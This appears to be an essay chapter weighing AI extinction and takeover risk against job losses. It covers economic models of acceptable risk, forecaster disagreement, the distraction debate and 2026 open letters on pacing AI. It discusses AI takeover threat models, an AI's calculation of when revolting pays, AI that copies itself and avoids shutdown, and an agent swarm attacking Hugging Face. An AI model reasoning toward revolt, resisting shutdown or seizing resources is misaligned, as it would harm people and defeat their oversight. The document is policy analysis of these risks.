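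How much an AI would compete with people for energy depends on how far it can reach. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people their share. While it was confined to the Earth, every field and reservoir it left to people would noticeably reduce what it had. People might therefore be in most danger soon after a takeover, when the AI would have to give up the most to spare them. A system that placed no value on human lives would have a reason not to spare people even if the sacrifice were tiny, so a small sacrifice would protect them only if the AI also had some motive for keeping them alive.

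One such motive might be a concern for people that survives training. In Soares's dialogue *But why would the AI kill us?*, an objector points out that plenty of horses are still around although cars replaced them. Soares agrees that an AI would not kill people if it enjoyed having them around the way people enjoy having horses, but says nobody yet knows how to make such an AI. The objector then hopes for an AI that cares at least a tiny bit, enough to leave people alone.

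In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to care about human freedom merely because its training data mention it. Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", they argue that it could interpret that phrase in many ways. It might hold humanity to the moral opinions of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change only in directions it preferred. It might also edit people to be more agreeable, much as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites. They add that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time today need not be 95 per cent nice in any sense that would matter later.

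These examples show that an AI's slight concern for people may not give them a good future, but in most of them people are still alive. The examples therefore support a prediction of lost control better than one of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are illustrations, not forecasts, and that they do not expect AI systems to have even this much concern for people.

Trade is the remaining reason for an AI to spare people. Comparative advantage alone does not protect someone whose land is worth more than her work, and the fear of making everyone's property less secure may not restrain an AI that no longer needs other owners. The philosopher Will MacAskill's more specific proposal, which he discussed with Rob Wiblin, is to train AI systems to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and set up institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them.

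An AI that is averse to risk needs a higher chance of success before it will revolt. Suppose an AI can keep 4 units of resources for certain by working with people, or try to seize all 100 units and end up with nothing if it fails. An AI that cares only about the average result will revolt if its chance of success is above 4 per cent. Now suppose the AI values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. Cooperation is then worth √4 = 2, and a revolt with a chance *p* of success is worth *p* × √100 = 10*p*, so the AI will revolt only if its chance is above 20 per cent.

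The higher threshold would give people more time. But if the AI became so capable that a revolt was almost certain to succeed, even strong risk aversion would no longer deter it, unless it also cared about keeping its word. Developers would also have to instil that risk aversion, which is itself an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one than making an AI love humanity.

Several writers expect people to survive a loss of control, or treat that as a serious possibility. Assadi thinks AIs will eventually control most property while people keep some of theirs. The essay *Varieties of Doom* discusses a fictional AI, CelestAI, that cares for people in a kind of terrarium. Everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise, and it arranges their friendships so that they forget this. Barak would still consider survival and comfort under AI rule a bad outcome, and guesses that if AI turns out badly,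 the most likely cause will be a "hot mess" of many failures with no single decisive event.

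## How to weigh transitional harm against a chance of extinction

Slowing AI down might lower the chance of extinction, but it would also postpone higher incomes and better medicine. Speeding it up might leave a tenth of the population poorer for years. Comparing these choices requires deciding how much lost income is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that everybody dies. Economists borrow a method for this from road safety and pollution control.

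Economists estimate the value of life from the risks people accept for money. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one in 10,000 of them annually, then 10,000 workers receive $10 million for each expected death. US safety agencies use a similar figure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old American might still live, which makes $250,000 a year. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. This means that an average person would give up about 6 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life, although nobody could pay the full amount for a whole year.

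### The break-even risk

The method also needs an assumption about how much richer people gain from extra money. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich someone already is. Set death at 0 and a year at today's average consumption at 6. If AI multiplies consumption by *G*, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln *G*. If AI also brings a one-off extinction risk *p*, the gamble is worth taking as long as

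(1 − *p*) × (6 + ln *G*) > 6

The two sides are equal at the break-even risk:

*p* = ln *G* / (6 + ln *G*)

For a doubling of consumption this is 0.69 / 6.69, or about 10 per cent. For a tenfold increase it is 2.30 / 8.30, or about 28 per cent.

These risks are very large, and they depend on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a relative risk aversion of 1), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. It is worth a quarter as much if risk aversion is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*G*. That is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only one in seven.

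| Consumption multiplied by | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

The table is an illustration, and small changes in its inputs matter. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones puts annual consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption then justifies a 13 per cent risk of extinction.

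The table also assumes that everyone's consumption rises equally. Suppose instead that average consumption rises tenfold because a tenth of the people consume 91 times as much as before, while the rest gain nothing. The break-even risk with logarithmic utility then falls from 28 to 7 per cent. If full automation sends most of the gains to the owners of capital, a forecast of enormous growth justifies much less risk than it would if the gains were shared equally.

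People with little money have more to gain from the gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, someone on half the average consumption would accept a 17 per cent risk to double their consumption, compared with 8 per cent for an average person. But for the very poor, the formula gives implausible results. It implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less and evidently find their lives worth living, so the formula should not be applied far beyond rich countries.

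### The price of a painful transition

The same scale can measure transitional harm. Suppose that 10 per cent of people lose half their income for five years. With logarithmic utility, each of them loses 0.69 a year, on the scale where a year of life is worth 6. Averaged over the whole population, the loss per person is

0.10 × 5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35

Extinction would take from each living person all their remaining years. If these number 40 on average, the loss is 40 × 6 = 240. The five bad years therefore do as much expected harm as an extinction risk of 0.35 / 240, or about one in 700.

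This calculation is also an illustration. It counts only people alive today and weights every year equally. Job losses can do damage that lasts well beyond the first five years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extinction risk that is equally bad |
|---|---|
| 10% of people lose half their income for five years | 0.14 points |
| The same, with a risk aversion of 2 | 0.21 points |
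| The same, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 0.23 points |
| Their incomes then stay 15% lower for 35 more years | 0.38 points |
| They recover financially but die a year earlier | 0.39 points |
| They lose half their income for life | 1.2 points |

Early death matters so much because losing one year of life counts as a loss of 6 units, whereas living five years on half income counts as a loss of about 3.5. If nine in ten people lost half their income for life, the harm would equal about 10 percentage points of extinction risk, though it would no longer be transitional.

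A government that accepted the harm in the first row to make AI safer would do more good than harm if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.14 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.8. The comparison depends on how far the measure lowers the risk, so a high risk that nobody can reduce justifies no sacrifice. The comparison changes if mass unemployment makes a later catastrophe more likely, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk suggests. If unemployment added 0.14 points to the risk of extinction, that increase alone would be as bad as all the lost income.

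### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones examines which assumptions determine whether the world should stop AI, without trying to settle the question itself. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. At first the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should continue. As they get richer, their lives become worth more in terms of consumption. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth ten years' consumption once people are 55 times richer, and they should then stop. Reaching that point takes 40 years, with a cumulative extinction risk of one in three.

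If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and people should never begin using the technology. Jones made up both risk figures. But someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 1 or 2 per cent can't use this model to decide between using the technology for 40 years and never using it.

Risk aversion matters just as much. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and a risk aversion of 2, the best time to stop is after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a total risk of 4 per cent.

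Jones's second model is closer to the break-even calculation. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is 35 per cent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 per cent with a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9 per cent with a risk aversion of 3. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit at a risk aversion of 2 would be 7.1 per cent. That is half the one in seven in the first table, because ordinary growth would eventually have made people much richer anyway.

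### Lives that AI might save

These low limits rise sharply if AI also cures diseases. When Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. A person with 40 years left who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death for the chance to live 80 years instead.

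The comparison is fair only if the medical advances require the dangerous AI. Systems that predict protein shapes already help to develop drugs, and nobody expects them to take over. If safer AI could deliver half the fall in the death rate, Jones's formula would give a limit of 18 per cent instead of 29. The limit would be lower still if it could also deliver some of the growth.

Another option is to wait. If a one-year pause delays the jump from 2 to 10 per cent growth, people are about 8 per cent poorer at every later date than they would have been. Over 40 years, this loss is as bad as about 1 percentage point of extinction risk with logarithmic utility, or 0.3 points with a risk aversion of 2. If AI would also have halved the death rate, five more people in every thousand die during the pause. This adds at most half a point, and less if most of them are old and had few years left.

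A pause therefore gives up a lot, and it achieves nothing if the same risk remains when it ends, so researchers have to use the time to make AI safer. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk cannot be lowered any further, but his model leaves this out. Houlden extended *The A.I. Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and found that some pause is best for certain input values.

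### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build an AI that will take over all important decisions. If all goes well, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, but they describe five ways it could go badly.

1. The AI cares about something other than people and uses up the resources they need.
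2. It looks after only part of what people need and leaves out something vital, such as fresh water.
3. It counts something deadly as a benefit, for example a new addictive drug.
4. Its aims are good, but rapid growth has side effects that build up until they are lethal, and it no longer accepts correction.
5. It stops working, and people can't run the machines they have come to depend on.

People die at once in the first case, but in the others disaster may come decades later, so the result depends heavily on how much the planner discounts the future. At 3 per cent a year, a loss in 100 years counts for a twentieth of the same loss today. A planner with this discount rate and logarithmic utility would accept certain human extinction in 42 years in return for the growth. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, extinction would have to be at least 196 years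 away.

In the main result, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction if risk aversion is 1.5, but up to 45 per cent if utility is logarithmic.

Most of the gap between 0.28 per cent and Jones's limits comes from the value each places on life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that, at a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for an average American. Jones uses six years' consumption because people's own choices suggest that value. Using his value in their formula, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 per cent. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people should refuse all but the tiniest risks.

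Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year. They add that even the very low risk estimate of the computer scientist Yann LeCun would justify at least 10 per cent, but they assume a risk of about 2 per cent once AI has taken over, while LeCun's own estimate is below 0.01 per cent overall. For a risk of 0.01 per cent, their formula gives about 0.2 per cent of consumption. In the United States that would still be almost $40 billion a year, whereas the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, according to a figure they cite.

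None of these models handles loss of control well if people survive it. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, along with extinction. Jones's model values only consumption and survival, so a comfortable life under AI rule would count as a success. One could instead give such a life a value in between. If people thought it half as good as the life they would otherwise have had, a 10 per cent chance of it would be as bad as a 5 per cent chance of extinction. But economists have no labour-market data from which to estimate how much people would pay to keep control of their future.

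### Whether going faster could be safer

The calculations so far leave out the dangers that exist without advanced AI, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress may therefore reduce the total risk of extinction.

Their first argument is that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology before it develops good defences, and each year in that stage carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 4.9 per cent. A world that stopped all progress in the middle of the stage would face the yearly risk forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

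The second argument is that as people get richer, they will give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more. Risk may then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has done in some countries. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. According to the December 2025 version of the paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

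This result holds when all technologies speed up together, so it does not show that racing to build superintelligence is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it may be better to speed up vaccines and hold back the tools for engineering viruses. In one of their examples, protection improves at its own pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could be such a case if alignment research needs a fixed number of years.

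Much of the fear about AI also concerns a single event, the creation of the first superintelligence, rather than a dangerous period that people could shorten. If trying a new technology for the first time carries a fixed risk, trying it earlier doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add, in a passage from the later version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth makes things worse if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Two laboratories training new systems at the same time, each afraid of coming second, might well take more than twice the risk of one working alone.

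The philosopher David Thorstad also criticised the wealth argument. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that Aschenbrenner's first version tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The 2024 version ties risk to technology and still finds that a careful planner can reduce it, but the world has no such planner. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft pointed out that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Jacob Coxon's quarrel with Anthropic concerned similar pressure among companies that are already very rich.

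### How much safety is worth buying

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000. Spreading that spending over 20 years would take nearly 6 per cent of GDP annually. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

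The argument is selfish in that it counts only people alive today, but it estimates the value of removing the whole risk. Jones's full model accounts for how much of the risk spending can remove. In his main example, extinction has a 1 per cent chance over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

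That recommendation does not fit his own figures. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version, the equations appear to count only one year of spending when people pay for ten. The same problem affects his 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, in which the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP and is zero in a third of cases.

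The simple calculation still holds. Each reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point in the risk is worth about $1,000 per American, or $340 billion for the country. A research programme that cost $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by three in a million. Good safety research can probably do at least that much, though nobody has measured its effect, and the tenth programme might achieve far less than the first.

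### Where the probabilities come from

This comparison depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can calculate from past cases. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner list personal estimates from under 0.01 per cent for LeCun to over 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with about 50 per cent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. They have little incentive to predict extinction, because no points could be awarded if it happened.

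Growiec and Prettner break the probability into four steps. Let *p*₁ be the chance that AI able to do all work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes control, *p*₃ the chance that its aims are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that good aims later go wrong beyond correction. The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If every step has a 50 per cent chance, the total is 19 per cent. The total is about the same if such AI is certain to arrive, has a 30 per cent chance of taking control, has a 30 per cent chance of having the wrong aims and, if it doesn't, has a 50 per cent chance of going wrong later. Two people can therefore agree on the total and disagree about what to do. Someone who believed the second set of estimates would care most about improving the 70 per cent chance that people keep control of such AI.

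The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why estimates differ so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. They discussed their reasons at length, but neither group moved much towards the other.

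The participants also looked for developments before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, a broader category that includes large falls in population or well-being.

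On the scale from the worked example, halving the incomes of a tenth of the population for five years is as bad as 0.14 percentage points of extinction risk. The sceptics should therefore reject a measure that does this much harm even if it would remove all the risk they see, while the worried group should accept it if it would remove one part in 140 of their estimated risk. Most disagreements about discounting or risk aversion change the result much less than this difference in risk estimates does.

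Averaging the two estimates would give about 10 per cent, which for practical purposes is close to the worried group's view. Some would call that unfair to the sceptics, who included people with excellent forecasting records. Those records come from questions about elections, prices and wars over a few months or years, so they are little help in judging who is right on a question that has no precedent. The worried group's expertise in AI does not settle it either. A cautious government might prefer measures that are worthwhile whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

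### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. If these people count, the case for caution seems to become overwhelming. In his 2025 paper, Jones includes a modest version of this argument by adding one future generation as large as the present one and valuing a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss from extinction, so the harm from the transition in the first worked example would equal 0.05 points of extinction risk instead of 0.14.

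Many philosophers see no reason to care less about people merely because they will live later. Others think that nobody is harmed by never having been born. Economists often discount the future for different reasons. One is the risk that people may die out from other causes before then. Another is that people today are impatient, but that is hard to justify as a reason to give less weight to other people's deaths.

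However, caring more about the future can justify accepting more risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model with logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 per cent. A patient planner gives more weight to centuries of future growth, and logarithmic utility keeps rising without limit as consumption grows.

Jones finds something similar with medicine. When he gives the distant future much more weight, the extinction risk worth accepting for an AI that halves the death rate rises above 90 per cent, even with a risk aversion of 3, because every later generation would live longer too. But this compares dangerous AI with a world that never finds the cures by other means. If a safer route to the same medicine took a century longer and humanity then lasted a million years, waiting would lose one ten-thousandth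 of the benefit. For anyone who cares about that whole period, this loss is much smaller than even a 1 per cent risk of losing all of it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Counting future people can also make the method useless. Suppose a thousand people will be born for every person alive today if humanity survives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then worse than the five-year transition. Nobody can estimate the effect of a law or a research grant that precisely, so supporters of almost any measure could claim that it lowers the risk by one in a million, and opponents that it raises the risk by as much.

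One answer is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, say one in 10,000. But fewer than one American in 8,000 dies on the roads in a year, and few people would stop regulating cars if the figure fell below that limit. The rule also fails when a large risk has many small causes. If a thousand precautions each removed a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, a government that followed the rule strictly might reject each one, although together they would remove 10 points.

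A better test is whether there is evidence that the measure works. Engineers can show that seat belts save lives even though each journey is very safe. A company that stores its model's weights securely can show that simulated attempts to steal them fail. There is no such evidence for a claim that some speech or subsidy will shift the odds of extinction by one in a million, and multiplying that figure by trillions of future lives does not provide any. Researchers also usually give probabilities for AI catastrophe that are not tiny. At 1 per cent, or even 0.1 per cent, the lives of people already born are alone enough to justify serious spending on any precaution that demonstrably lowers the risk.

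## What to do first

People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might support the same precautions as people who put it at 20 per cent, but disagree with them about what a government should do first. Legislators have limited time, and some critics think warnings about extinction take up too much of it.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of other AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* collected some of the objections. The computer scientist Deborah Raji asked why something had to be an existential risk to matter. Emily Bender, a linguist, called the statement a media stunt that drew attention away from exploitative work, biased systems and surveillance.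 Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought it suited companies that would rather not discuss where their data came from. Soon afterwards, the editors of Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial.

A warning can benefit a company and still be true, and the signatories' motives do not settle whether it drew attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each of them. One step is that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did create hype, people may not have neglected present harms because of it. The paper does accept that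 executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

The opposite claim is that talk of jobs distracts from survival. Daniel Kokotajlo comes close to it when he calls losing your job the least of your worries, but he is ranking the risks without arguing that one distracts from the other. One argument might be that a senator who has passed a retraining bill feels she has dealt with AI. This is somewhat plausible, given that Senator Blumenthal misread Altman's warning as one about jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts both claims. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he admits that one cause sometimes crowds out another but thinks people should generally assume that such accusations are false.

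### What the survey experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the original claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

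Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely it was to cause them within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing these immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

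In a contrary result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found no such difference, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

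The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about jobs, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with 12 hearing days for AI must divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding does not settle the question of funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. Researchers could test that argument by counting hearings, staff and grants before and after May 2023. Hoes and Gilardi's article also does not test the reverse effect, whether news about jobs makes people less concerned about extinction.

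### Two statements in one month

In July 2026, two groups published statements on AI within 15 days of each other. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised "We Must Act Now", the economists' letter about a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

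| | We Must Act Now | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13 July | 28 July |
| Signatories | More than 200 at first, including 16 Nobel laureates; nearly 2,000 within days | 1,224 AI company employees |
| Danger named | Large-scale job displacement | AI development that outruns people's ability to understand or control it |
| Request | Incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI to complement people | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development |
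| Not mentioned | Loss of control, extinction | Jobs, extinction |

Neither group asked anyone to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, but did not want a pause.

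The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation among the signatories of the economists' statement, and both also signed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and that their chief economists signed the statement. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped to organise the economists, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and Cunningham works at the model evaluator METR.

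People who disagree about whether AI threatens human survival can still agree about jobs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the economists' statement. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) quotes his reason for signing the second, that leaving the matter to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind". Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01 per cent, also signed the economists' statement.

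The employees' letter had narrower support than its famous names suggest. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of the staff at Google's AI laboratory, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics asked why China would wait, or suspected the big companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories could "just stop". The letter answers that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure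 explains why none has stopped, but it does not excuse a company from taking the precautions it can.

### Why some people refused to sign

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* explains that the organisers of "We Must Act Now" won broad support by keeping the statement short and vague. That vagueness was Noah Smith's first complaint in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). He feared that the organisers would later publish specific policies and that readers would assume he supported them.

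He also thought he could guess one of the policies, because Daron Acemoglu had helped revise the text and has argued for years that people should steer AI towards complementing workers. Smith thinks this is impossible because inventors don't know how others will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within years, but hospitals went on to hire more of them. Smith's objection is strong against a panel that picks which AI research to fund, but weaker against changes that require no such predictions, such as taxing wages less and machines more.

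Smith thought doing nothing might be the best economic policy for now, because employment in the United States was about as high as before ChatGPT. But he called AI "a very severe security threat" and wrote that people must act on it. His priorities are therefore close to those of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although he expects people to have well-paid jobs for a long time.

Andrew McAfee, who has written books with Brynjolfsson, published an edited version of the statement instead of signing it. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects that the original mentions lost jobs before higher living standards. He also dislikes building new institutions before anyone knows what AI will do, because existing ones may be good enough and new ones may do harm. In his version, he treats the gains as certain and calls for the ability to respond quickly when problems appear.

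McAfee's approach suits job losses better than loss of control. A government can still compensate a dismissed accountant after she has struggled for a year, but nobody could undo an AI takeover. One of his readers also doubted that institutions could catch up with systems that move faster than anyone can legislate.

Nate Soares criticised "Pacing the Frontier" for being too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he says that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapsing at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it at 90 per cent, the authorities would close it. He thinks the signatories use "emerging risks" to mean machines that could replace humanity, while the public will take it to mean a few break-ins. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was worth accepting to get so many signatures. That may be right for a letter, but legislators who believe the danger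 is a few break-ins will write rules that cover only break-ins.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Six weeks after signing the employees' letter, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but did not give it as a reason for slowing down.

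In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside models.

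Anthropic's CEO proposed a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported the plan, but he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

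Holding models back from release would protect some jobs for a while, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was a research system that OpenAI never planned to release. Outside evaluators could help in such a case only if they saw models during training and internal use.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

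In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) partly answers him with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

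In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts the rules would have enough force, since a company determined to mislead an auditor could probably write a risk report that passed. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part.

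### Whom each policy would help

Most proposals for dealing with AI do much more about one danger than about the others.

| Policy | For people who lose work | For people's lasting influence | Against an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI profits or capital | Pay for support | Help while the state can collect them | Little effect; slowing AI costs the state revenue |
| Public ownership stakes | Replace some lost wages | Give people a claim on AI's profits | Little effect; slowing AI costs every owner |
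| Income support | Prevents poverty | Leaves people dependent on the government | Little effect |
| Job protection | Slows layoffs | Keeps people needed for longer | Little effect |
| Outside evaluation of models | Little effect | Little effect, unless it covers dependence on AI | Helps if evaluators see internal systems |
| Slower development | Gives workers time but delays gains | Gives institutions time | Helps if researchers use the time well |

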